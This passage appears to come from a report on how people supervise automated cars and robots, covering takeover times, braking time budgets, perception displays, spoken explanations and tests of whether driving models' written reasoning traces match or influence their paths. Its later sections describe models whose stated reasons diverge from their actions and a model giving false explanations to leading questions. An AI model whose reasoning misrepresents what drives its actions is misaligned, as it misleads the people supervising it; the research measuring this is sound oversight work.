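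In one drive, participants read words aloud from roadside signs, which kept their eyes up. In the other, they also had to find upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen. Drivers eventually took over after all 360 failures, but they took longer with the touchscreen task, apparently 2.18 seconds on average against 1.49 without it. (The article prints these means the other way round, which contradicts its own conclusion.) They also let the centre of the car cross into the next lane after about one failure in five with the touchscreen task (35 times) and one in twelve without it (15 times).

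The two experiments gave drivers very different cues. When the Leeds car drifted, it could only mean that the car had stopped steering. The Gothenburg car was following its lane perfectly, and the only sign of trouble was an obstacle that a better system would have avoided. The Leeds drivers also knew from the written instructions that failures would occur, and there was one every one to three minutes. Their average response time fell from 2.21 seconds at the first failure of a drive or road type to 1.57 seconds at the third. Louw and colleagues expect people to respond more slowly, and to miss more failures, in real use.

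The consequences of a late response also differed. The Leeds drivers had no obstacle to hit, so those who responded late ended up out of position but could recover. They had less time on bends, however. Although they responded faster there than on straights (1.52 seconds against 2.41), probably because they could see the car leaving the curve, 32 of the 50 lane excursions happened on bends. The bends had a radius of 1,000 metres, so at 70 mph a car that stopped turning altogether would have its centre over the line of a 3.65-metre lane in about two seconds. A driver who responded after 1.5 seconds would have about half a second to bring it back.

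### The time budget at 30 metres per second

The time budget is the time between the moment when a supervisor could first see an error and the last moment at which a correction still works. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, it depends on the distance D at which the obstacle becomes visible, the speed v and the braking rate a:

time budget = D ÷ v − v ÷ 2a

The first term is the time the car would take to reach the obstacle at constant speed. The second is how long before that moment the driver must start braking. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with firm braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 90 metres to stop. It would cover that distance in three seconds at constant speed, so the driver must brake at least three seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. If the driver could first see the obstacle from 200 metres away, or 6.7 seconds at that speed, the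 budget is 6.7 − 3, or 3.7 seconds.

| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Look up and find the obstacle | 0.7 s | 21 m |
| Understand that it is stationary and in the lane | 0.8 s | 24 m |
| Decide that the car will not stop for it | 0.7 s | 21 m |
| Move a foot and press the brake | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Brake to a standstill | 6.0 s | 90 m |
| Total | 8.7 s | 171 m |

The split between the first four steps is only illustrative. Their total, 2.7 seconds, is close to the average of 2.72 seconds calculated from 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). If visibility is 200 metres, this driver stops with 29 metres to spare.

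Braking even slightly too late leads to a fast impact, because the car loses most of its speed near the end of the braking distance. A driver who brakes half a second after the last moment at which the car could still stop in time hits the obstacle at about 44 km/h, and one who brakes a full second late hits it at about 62 km/h.

Swerving takes less road than braking. At a steady sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, a car moves two metres sideways in one second and covers 30 metres of road at this speed, although the driver then has to straighten the car and needs an empty lane to move into. In Gothenburg, drivers braking at 5 metres per second squared would have had to start within about 1.1 seconds of the lead car's lane change to stop in time. All 55 drivers who avoided the object steered, and only six also braked.

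The second term of the formula is close to zero for slow machines. A home robot moving at half a metre per second can stop within a few centimetres, so its supervisor has almost all the time before contact to react. A remote supervisor loses some of that time to network delay.

### A quick response and a safe one

Zhang and colleagues define takeover time as the time from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first intervention. They collected 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, from experiments with 4,556 participants. In comparisons within the same experiment, holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds, while looking at something without holding it added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first.

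Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. The slowest average comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Across all the studies, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. Drivers may therefore take over slowly because they are being careful, or quickly because they are in trouble.

An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), which Zhang and colleagues summarise, gives average takeover times for the four most common time budgets. In these studies, the time budget runs until the collision or other limit, so it includes time when braking would already be too late. The last column of the table applies these averages to the example above, assuming drivers respond by braking firmly from 30 metres per second.

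| Time until the limit | Average takeover time | Time left | Outcome at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s | Impact at about 67 km/h |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s | Impact at about 64 km/h |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s | Stops 9 m short |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s | Stops 29 m short |

The fastest responders in the table have the worst crash. Their speed makes up for only part of the time they didn't have.

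Even the comfortable rows describe an average driver. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individuals can take much longer than the mean and that collisions are outliers. Drivers who never intervene, like those in Gothenburg who hit the object without steering or braking, have no takeover time. The evidence also comes overwhelmingly from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Only 34 of the 520 averages come from conditions without a takeover request, so this literature contains much more evidence on announced failures than on silent ones.

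The meta-analysis measured how soon people took over, not how well, as Martens and Zhang also note. A faster takeover can be a worse one, as on the Leeds bends, where drivers responded sooner but left their lane more often. A review, *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, found that the time budget, practice, silent failures and handheld tasks all significantly affect how long people take. More factors affect how well they control the car afterwards, including trust, fatigue and alcohol, so a tired driver may take over as quickly as a rested one but steer worse.

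More time does seem to improve the manoeuvre. Liang's 2025 systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cites Zhang and colleagues for the finding that longer time budgets lead to slower but better takeovers. Their meta-analysis did not measure takeover quality, so Radlmayr and Bengler's 2015 review of eleven studies is better support for the claim that quality improves. They judged any time budget under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver.

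### Waiting to see what the car will do

A supervisor often can't tell an error from a correct action that hasn't started yet. A car that will brake for an obstacle behaves the same as one that has failed to detect it, until the first car starts to slow. In the left-turn example, the yellow arrow was plainly visible, but the driver couldn't tell whether the car had missed it or hadn't responded yet.

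Suppose the automation normally brakes at a rate b, gentler than the driver's firm braking at a. If the driver waits until the car should have begun to slow, the time left before the driver's own last moment is:

time left = (v ÷ 2) × (1 ÷ b − 1 ÷ a)

| Car's normal braking | Distance at which it should begin | Time left for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 225 m | 4.5 s |
| 3 m/s² | 150 m | 2.0 s |
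| 4 m/s² | 113 m | 0.75 s |

Only the first row gives the driver more than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. A driver willing to brake at 8 metres per second squared, which requires good tyres and a good road surface, would have 3.1 seconds in the second row instead of 2.0. These times are generous because they assume the driver knows exactly where the car normally starts to brake and is already watching for it. They also suggest that a system that brakes early and gently is easier to supervise than one that brakes late and skilfully, even if both always stop safely.

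Drivers do appear to wait for the automation to act. Pipkorn and colleagues describe an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019) in which a car ahead braked and adaptive cruise control, which normally slows for the car ahead, failed without warning. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed. One explanation is that drivers respond to looming, the growth of an approaching object in the field of view, and tolerate more of it when they expect the car to brake. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a similar delay in a simulator, where drivers supervising the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers and came closer in time to a collision. Most manual drivers had acted before the hazard fully developed.

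A supervisor could intervene at the first doubt instead of waiting for clearer evidence, but this would cause many false alarms. Each second of waiting improves the evidence, but a vehicle moving at 108 km/h travels 30 metres in that time.

Operators would also not need to wait if they knew in advance what the machine can't do. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise situations in which the automation would predictably fail. They watched differently as those situations approached, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when a failure was unpredictable. The Gothenburg drivers had also been told about objects in the lane, but many still expected the car to act. Perhaps half an hour of faultless driving influenced them more than the briefing. Such training can cover only failures that somebody has foreseen.

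### When the system asks for help

A takeover request makes clear who is supposed to act. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) describes a later test-track experiment with the same obstacle and the same kind of lane change by the lead car. This time the drivers used a system that did not need supervision and asked them to take over before the event, and none of them crashed.

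Drivers who could ignore the road until the car asked them to take over did better than drivers who had to supervise the car throughout. These results come from separate experiments that differed in both the drivers' role and the warning, so they can't show how much the request contributed by itself. But a driver who has taken over knows that the car will not brake for the obstacle, so has no reason to wait and see whether it will.

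In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers took over 0.58 seconds sooner on average when the car issued a request. The type of request made a bigger difference, with drivers responding about 1.4 seconds sooner to requests with a sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, although few studies tested this.

Drivers also use up part of the time a takeover request gives them, because they have to put down whatever they are holding, find the wheel and pedals, and switch off the automation before they can steer around anything. In Pipkorn's road tests, drivers looked at the road less than in ordinary manual driving for up to 15 seconds after the request, partly because they were looking at the instruments. A driver can therefore be in control of the car, by any measure of takeover time, and still not be watching the road properly.

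UN Regulation 157 gives drivers some time to respond. If a driver doesn't answer a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins its minimum-risk manoeuvre, according to Pipkorn's account of the 2021 text, which covered low-speed systems. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time, and Walch and colleagues (2017) judged it adequate in a review. A car travelling at 30 metres per second would cover 300 metres in that time.

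As Pipkorn points out, the ten-second rule assumes that the system can detect a problem and notify the driver more than ten seconds ahead. That is realistic for a motorway exit or roadworks marked on a map. In the Gothenburg event, the garbage bag on the road first came into view 11 seconds before the car reached it, so a system relying on its own sensors would have had one second to recognise it from 200 metres away.

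## Displays and explanations of what the machine perceives

A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake can usually see the road well enough, but doesn't know what the car has detected or what it is about to do. In the left-turn example, a dashboard might have shown that the car was following the straight-ahead light and was not planning to stop, and the driver could have braked before the car missed its braking point.

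Displays of what a machine has detected and decided are meant to help people catch its errors. In a vehicle, this works only if the display shows the error and the driver looks at the display, compares it with the road and still has time to act.

### What a display leaves out

Each kind of intermediate output makes some errors visible and hides others.

| Output | Errors it can expose | Errors it can hide |
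|---|---|---|
| Boxes around detected objects | An object that isn't there, a wrong label, a box in the wrong place | A missed object, or a bad decision about an object the car detected correctly |
| Segmentation overlay, which colours each part of the scene by category | A pedestrian in the colour used for road | A wrong speed or distance, or a bad decision |
| Planned path drawn on the road | A turn into the wrong lane, a path through an obstacle | The reason for the path, and a failure to stop if the line doesn't show speed |
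| Uncertainty signal | A scene that the system itself rates as doubtful | An error made with high confidence |
| Spoken or written reason | A false statement about the scene, a bad decision stated openly | Anything the sentence omits |

Boxes make false detections easy to catch, because the driver can see that the road inside the box is empty. A missed cyclist gets no box, so the driver has to spot the cyclist on the road and then realise that a box is missing, which takes almost as much watching as driving without a display. People are also worse at noticing what is missing than what is present. Anne Treisman and Janet Souther showed in 1985 that people quickly find a circle with a line through it among plain circles, but are much slower to find a plain circle among circles with lines.

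A segmentation overlay does better in this respect. It colours every part of the scene, so a pedestrian the network has missed takes on the colour of the road or wall behind. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which such an overlay improved people's awareness of the situation without changing their trust or mental effort. Better awareness should help a supervisor, but the result doesn't show that people would notice a wrongly coloured pedestrian.

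Showing the car's planned path can reveal a bad decision before the car carries it out. In the left-turn case, though, a line curving through the junction would look the same whether the car was about to stop or accelerate, unless the line ended at the planned stopping point or changed colour with speed. In another experiment that Colley and colleagues summarise, showing the car's planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort. Greater trust can have drawbacks in a supervisor. All 21 drivers who hit the obstacle in Gothenburg had reported high trust that the car would cope.

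Designers often treat trust as a goal in itself. In a three-day study with 74 people, Colley and colleagues let software tune a windscreen display for some of them. The software could adjust 16 settings, including whether each layer of information appeared and how transparent it was, and proposed designs based on people's ratings of trust, perceived safety, mental effort, acceptance and looks. Software tuned to these ratings could fade out the layer that exposes the car's mistakes if people felt safer without it. That may not matter in the Level 4 car this study simulated, where passengers don't have to catch errors, but it would in a car that needs supervision.

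A written reason can mislead without containing a false word. The left-turn model's sentence about the green light was true, and the driver would have had to notice that it left out the arrow. (Whether such sentences reflect what determined the car's action is a separate problem.)

### Signals of doubt

An uncertainty display shows the driver when the system rates its own perception or control as unreliable, so it gives warning of some failures that would otherwise be silent. Two simulator experiments from 2013 produced results that appear to conflict. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller and colleagues found that an icon of a confused face with open palms increased situation awareness and trust. Helldin and colleagues used seven bars on the instrument panel to show how well the car could cope in changing weather. Their drivers took over sooner but trusted the automation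 less. They also spent more time on other tasks, which suggests that the bars helped them choose when to watch.

For supervision, the earlier takeovers matter more than the trust ratings, because drivers who learn that a car copes badly with snow ought to trust it less in snow. The designs may also explain part of the disagreement. Drivers may take an icon that appears only in doubtful moments to mean that all is well the rest of the time, whereas bars that are often below full strength constantly remind them of the car's limits. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

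Kunze (2019), in *Automation transparency*, found that drivers who saw information about the automation's uncertainty adjusted their trust, became more aware of the situation before critical events, and took over more safely. But the visual display also significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks.

These benefits depend on how closely the system's reported uncertainty tracks its errors. Suppose a car misreads one junction in a thousand, and its uncertainty signal lights up at 70% of the junctions it misreads and 2% of those it reads correctly. Over 100,000 junctions, the signal would light up for 70 errors and 1,998 correct readings. Only about one signal in 30 would mark an error, so drivers would soon learn to discount it, as people discount other signs of rare errors. The remaining 30 of the 100 errors would trigger no signal, and drivers who had learned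 to relax when the signal was off would be especially likely to miss them.

The driver also has to see the signal. Kunze (2017), in *Enhancing driving safety*, points out that existing displays require regular glances at the instrument panel, so drivers may miss a change. Each glance also takes their eyes off the road, where many errors would be visible.

Projecting the information onto the windscreen avoids having to look down, but people can look straight at something and still not notice it. In a NASA flight-simulator experiment from around 1980, some airline pilots landing with flight data projected into their view ahead failed to notice another aircraft on the runway. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) describes a test of the same danger on real roads. People drove a car while reading projected text messages and reporting what they saw ahead. According to the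 paper, understanding of the problem in road vehicles is limited.

### Comparing an explanation with the road

Drivers can keep their eyes on the road while they listen to a spoken explanation, so they can check it immediately. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, studied how people react when some of those explanations are wrong. They put 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator for three automated drives of about four or five minutes each. The car announced what it had detected and why it was stopping, moving or changing lane.

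In one drive the explanations were vague. The car called every cyclist, motorbike and van a "vehicle", and every traffic light a "traffic sign" without giving its colour, which hid any misidentification. The other two drives had specific explanations. In one, one of the 22 explanations was wrong, for example calling a car a van. In the other, 12 of 24 were wrong, for example calling a pedestrian a cyclist or describing a green light as switched off. The errors never affected the driving.

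| Average result | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (7-point scale) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (7-point scale) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Feeling of wanting to take over (7-point scale) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per drive | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

The results don't show that vague explanations made people feel less safe, although the paper's abstract gives that impression. Perceived safety was only 0.04 points lower with vague explanations than with specific ones with few errors, and the difference was not statistically significant. The average gap between vague explanations and specific ones with many errors was larger, but also not significant. Perceived safety was significantly lower with many errors than with few. Anxiety was also higher with many errors than in either of the other drives. With many errors,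 people felt a stronger urge to take over than with vague explanations, but not a significantly stronger one than with few errors.

Omeiza and colleagues did not let anyone take control, so the experiment measured feelings and can't show whether people would have caught an error that mattered. The closest measure of detection is how often people pressed a button, which they had been told to do whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. With 12 wrong explanations, people pressed 4.9 times on average. Even if every press had marked a different wrong explanation, they would have caught only about four in ten. This is not a fair hit rate, though, because nobody had asked them to report errors, and a passenger may not feel unsafe on hearing a car called a van.

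Passengers did notice that something was wrong overall. After the drive with many errors, 25 of the 39 said the explanations were implausible. One wrote that they would have liked to look at the buildings but felt they had to check the car's decisions. Frequent, obvious errors can evidently keep people watching, but a car that made so many would probably never go on sale.

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested the effect of wrong explanations separately from that of bad driving in a larger experiment. They showed 232 people, mostly young adults, videos of automated driving lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Each person watched nine scenes, each in three versions with identical driving. In one version of one scene, the car correctly announced that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. In another, it announced the right action but gave a cyclist as the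 reason, and in the third it wrongly announced that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

When the car's explanation was right, people rated their confidence in its driving at 5.16 out of 10. That rating fell to 3.68 when the reason was wrong and to 2.84 when the action was wrong as well. The share who would rather rely on the car than take control themselves fell from about 37% to 24% and then to 16%. Ratings fell more if the action the car wrongly announced would have caused a crash.

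So people do compare what a car tells them with what they can see, at least when they are watching short clips for that purpose and have nothing else to do. They also treat a bad explanation as evidence of bad driving, which is reasonable if the same perception system feeds both the explanations and the driving. If a separate model writes the explanations, bad ones could lead a driver to take over from a car that was driving well, and good ones could keep a driver calm while the car drove badly.

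The car drove safely throughout both experiments, so neither tested a car that gives a plausible reason for doing something dangerous, which is the case that most worries a supervisor.

### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define overreliance as a behavior, such as accepting a wrong output, rather than a level of trust in a system. They argue that people who are short of time or mental capacity may accept a model's output without checking it.

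In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believed the system anyway. Kaufman's group expects car passengers to do better, since most adults can tell a cyclist from a pedestrian but can't check a medical diagnosis.

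Other experiments have found that explanations reduce overreliance, and the effort needed to check the AI's answers may partly explain the difference. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI also highlighted its route, because following the route was much quicker than solving the maze. On easy mazes, where people could easily check the answer themselves, the explanations had little effect.

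A simple comparison captures the trade-off. Checking is worth the effort when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong output and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a household robot's plan is wrong one time in a hundred, and a wrong plan costs a minute of tidying up. The expected loss is 0.6 seconds per plan, so a check that takes two seconds isn't worthwhile, but one that takes half a second is. An explanation helps if it makes checking cheaper. It does harm if it sounds so competent that people lower their estimate of p and stop checking.

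Drivers can check an explanation most easily when it is about something in plain view. If the car highlights the traffic light it is responding to, the driver can see at a glance if that light is for another lane. A highlight on the windscreen, lined up with the real light, should be quicker to check than one on a dashboard map, which the driver first has to match to the junction. A message that there is time to merge is much harder to check, because the driver has to judge the speed of the traffic behind, which is most of the effort of merging.

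Language models can now write such explanations for robots' plans. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people spot bad plans. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms with two grippers. One planner was a conventional search program that was always right, and the other was the language model GPT-4o, whose plans in the experiment were right half the time. People judged two plans from each version of each planner and earned a bonus for accuracy.

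With explanations, people correctly judged an average of 1.76 of the language model's two plans (88%), compared with 1.52 (76%) without them. Their judgement improved while their trust in the planner hardly changed, which on the face of it is what a supervisor needs.

The design of the experiment undermines this result. The explanation began by stating whether the plan was correct, and people saw it before they accepted or rejected the plan. Without explanations, they had to decide before learning this. Even when people had been given the answer, they got about 12% of their judgements wrong. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, whereas a language model that produces a faulty plan can't be relied on to explain exactly what is wrong with it. The result shows that people make better use of a plan when someone reliable has already checked it.

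Chen and colleagues also let people choose a step and have the model rewrite the plan from there. Accuracy fell to 69%. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 after the revision, compared with 3.85 for the same planner without revision. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that people assumed the revision had fixed the plan, even though the same model wrote both.

A supervisor with doubts could also question the machine, but a leading question may produce a false answer. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to explain five driving scenes. It explained all five correctly when asked ordinary questions, but gave false explanations when asked misleading ones, such as why a car was turning left when it was turning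 right. Five hand-picked scenes can't show how often this would happen, but a driver who has misread the scene is the one likely to ask such a question.

### Stopping a robot before it makes the mistake

An explanation takes time to hear. One explanation in Omeiza and colleagues' simulator was "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". At an ordinary rate of 150 words a minute, those seven words take 2.8 seconds to say, slightly longer than the average takeover in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared. A car at 30 metres per second would travel 84 metres in that time. Atakishiyev and colleagues report that people most want explanations in critical and near-crash situations, which leave the least time for listening.

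A display helps most if it reveals a decision well before the machine acts on it. Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues tested this in *Mirror Eyes* (2025) with a robot built at Honda's research institute in Germany. The robot has two arms and a moving head, with eyes on a screen. In one condition, the eyes only turned towards the target of the robot's attention. In the other, each pupil also showed a small mirror image of the target, such as the plate where the robot was about to put a bottle.

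The 33 participants asked the robot to move objects on a table and had to say "stop" if they noticed it doing the wrong thing. The researchers did not explain the eyes to them. Each person watched three actions in each condition: one where the robot did as asked, one where it picked up the wrong object, and one where it picked up the right object but took it to the wrong plate.

| Robot's mistake | Average time to "stop", plain eyes | Average time to "stop", mirror eyes |
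|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 5.52 s | 4.66 s |
| Wrong plate | 15.76 s | 14.58 s |
| Both combined | 10.32 s | 9.47 s |

The mirror images saved less than a second on average, but they could have saved far more. When the robot was going to use the wrong plate, its eyes showed the plate well before the arm moved there, and a few participants stopped it about ten seconds earlier than anyone did with plain eyes. Krüger and colleagues observed that most of the others also seemed to notice the wrong plate early, but waited until the arm's movement confirmed it before they spoke.

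The same hesitation makes drivers wait to see whether the car will brake. It persisted here even though the display had made it much clearer what the robot was attending to. Krüger and colleagues suggest that people couldn't be sure why the robot was looking at the plate, since it might only have been scanning the table. They expect people to interrupt earlier with practice. A separate signal might also help by showing when the robot had chosen a target and wasn't just looking at it.

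The conditions favoured the participants. They knew they were looking for errors, the robot made a mistake in two out of every three actions, and the session took about 15 minutes. The results are also about how soon people stopped a wrong action, so they don't show how often mirror eyes might lead someone to stop a correct one.

Of these recent experiments, only Krüger's timed people catching a machine's mistake as it happened. Chen's scored people's judgement of written plans, while Omeiza, Kaufman and Colley mainly collected ratings of safety, trust or comfort. Such ratings can't replace measurements of how well people detect errors. With the mirror eyes, people's average score on a six-item questionnaire about how well they felt they could follow the robot's information processing rose from 3.42 to 4.90. This was a large improvement, but they said "stop" only 0.85 seconds sooner.

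## Whether a robot's written reasoning shows what drives its actions

In most of those experiments, researchers chose the explanations and knew which ones were wrong. A reasoning VLA model writes its own explanation before each movement, and nobody has checked it by the time the machine moves. A supervisor could use this trace to predict what the machine will do. The supervisor, or software acting for them, could also correct a mistaken sentence in time to try to change what the machine does. In recent tests, the predictions were often wrong, and corrections improved a car's driving but not a robot arm's work.

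### How a sentence becomes a path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from the camera images and the words so far. A decoder then starts with random numbers and refines them in steps until they form a path. The probability of a particular trace and path is

P(trace, path | scene) = P(trace | scene) × P(path | trace, scene)

where "scene" covers the images and the car's recent movement. The last term includes both the scene and the trace because the decoder draws on both. If it relies mostly on the images, the sentence is only a commentary that runs alongside the driving.

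NVIDIA tried to tie the model's written reasoning to the car's actions through its training examples. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, earlier collections of driving explanations often described the scene without giving a cause for the car's action, or cited events that hadn't happened yet. NVIDIA's labelling method links each reasoning trace to one driving decision from a fixed set and includes only the factors behind that decision. This teaches the model to write explanations that sound causal, but it can't ensure that the decoder uses them.

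Researchers have tested four properties of traces.

| Property | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| True | The trace describes the scene correctly and proposes a suitable action | Compare the trace with the images |
| Matching | The machine does what the trace proposes | Compare the trace with the path |
| Influential | The path depends on what the trace means | Change the trace and see whether the path changes |
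| Correctable | A corrected trace changes the action in the intended way | Replace a wrong trace with a right one |

A robot's reasoning trace can match its actions without influencing them, just as a passenger can say "we're turning left" whenever the driver signals left. A supervisor can use such a trace to predict what the robot will do for as long as the match holds. But if the trace and the robot's path agree only because both usually follow from the same images, they may disagree in an unusual scene, when the supervisor most needs a warning. Faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what determines the action, therefore requires the trace to influence the action as well as match it.

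### True sentences and matching paths

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 traces and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 as it drove through simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Two of the researchers judged the traces against the camera video. They accepted a trace if its claims about the scene were accurate, its proposed action was safe and its reasons supported that action. Fifty of the traces failed, and 43 of those contained a false or unsupported claim about the scene, such as that a vehicle in the next lane was directly ahead.

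The traces were much better for routine driving. The researchers accepted 61 of 75 traces about keeping to a lane and 40 of 52 about following another vehicle, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 10 about accelerating to overtake. A driver who checked the traces on an ordinary commute would overestimate the quality of those about lane changes.

Even when the trace was sound, the path did not match it in 26 of 100 pairs, including one where the path turned left into the kerb. Only 74 of the 150 pairs, about half, had both a sound trace and a path that followed it. Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety, and one person labelled most of them, so these figures are not rates for everyday driving.

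Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found even less agreement about left and right. They tested Alpamayo 1.5, the earlier Alpamayo-R1 and two other driving models, AutoVLA and ORION. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. Alpamayo-R1's path did so in 59 of 121. But AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of drives and 66 of 74 on another.

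The Alpamayo figures may overstate how often the trace contradicts the path. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the trace proposed a nudge to the left on a road that bent right. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which looks like a contradiction. Relative to its lane, though, the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of centre, as the trace proposed. Manalu and colleagues judged left or right by where the path ended, so if they measured from the car's initial heading, bends in the road would have produced some false contradictions. AutoVLA's high score also has another possible explanation. The model receives a driving instruction as input, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the sentence and the turn.

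### Rewriting the reasons

Manalu and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning affects the path it produces. They let each model write its reasoning trace and produce a path, then replaced the trace with an edited one and had the model produce a new path from the same images. Some edits changed the decision written in the trace, for example from nudging right to nudging left. Others replaced the text with meaningless dots or removed it.

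A decoder might react to any new wording, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also tried a paraphrase of each trace, and subtracted the movement it caused from the movement caused by the edit. For a yardstick, they blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved:

relative effect = (movement after the edit − movement after a paraphrase) ÷ movement with the cameras blanked

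When a language model rewrote Alpamayo 1.5's decision, the path moved an average of 0.64 metres more than it did after a paraphrase. Blanking the cameras moved the path 3.28 metres, so the extra movement from rewriting the decision was 19.5% as large.

| Edit to the trace | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changed by a language model | 10.1% | −0.7% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
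| Decision negated with a fixed template | 1.4% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 18.3% |
| Decision copied from another scene | 4.3% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Text replaced with dots | 17.1% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Text removed | 25.9% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 0.2% |

(The ORION figures come from a different set of drives. A negative figure means that the edit moved the path less than a paraphrase did.)

Removing the text changed AutoVLA's and ORION's paths more than changing its recommendation did. Their paths depend much less on what the text means than on whether it is there. For ORION, this may be because the planner receives an internal summary from the language model instead of the words a person would read. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, changes of meaning had by far the largest effects. It has the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1 but went through an extra round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises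 and receives rewards for good results. That training may have strengthened the link between the text and the path.

Manalu and colleagues still call the link between the written reasoning and the path weak, because even the most effective edit moved Alpamayo 1.5's path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. That is a demanding comparison, since a car with no cameras has lost nearly everything it needs, but a comparison with ordinary braking also suggests that the link is weak. After six seconds, a car that brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared from 50 km/h is 36 metres behind one that keeps its speed. Changing the written decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by about two metres on average. Many edits would have required a smaller change than braking, such as a nudge within the lane, but a decoder that simply carried out the written decision would probably have moved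 the path further.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber's self-driving laboratory, found a similar difference between models. Of the three models tested, ORION had the reasoning traces that best matched its actions, but the traces had no real influence on those actions. Alpamayo 1.5's traces matched less well but strongly influenced what it did. A supervisor who judged the models by how well their traces matched their driving would wrongly trust ORION over Alpamayo 1.5.

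Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to erase the object that a trace gave as its reason, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadows, from every camera view. Then they ran the model again. The new traces never referred to the missing object as if it were still there, which is good evidence that the models draw their reasons from the images. But the paths didn't always follow the new traces. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's first trace called for nudging right because of a truck. With the truck erased, the new trace called for nudging left because of another vehicle, yet the path stayed about the same. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but don't report how often they occur.

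### Rewarding accuracy and rewarding consistency

Rewarding a model for good driving doesn't necessarily improve its explanations. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves the machine's performance and faithful if it reflects how the machine chose its action. They used 200 scenes to compare the output of Alpamayo, a driving model, before and after reinforcement learning, and a person judged whether each written reasoning trace fitted the scene. The later version often planned a more accurate path even when its trace was no better, and sometimes when its trace was worse.

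They then trained their own planner in several ways. It wrote a description of the scene, a justification and a short decision before giving a path. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro checked five links between these parts, including whether the description matched the images and whether the path matched the justification. The table gives results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany, though the planner was trained on American roads.

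| Training | Average path error | All five links consistent | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Rewards for accurate paths and consistency | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Rewarding accuracy alone improved consistency a good deal. The two conflict only near the top of the range, where raising consistency by another 18 percentage points added about 15 centimetres of path error. That trade-off seems reasonable for a car that somebody has to supervise. But even the most consistent planner produced a path that didn't fit its justification 29% of the time.

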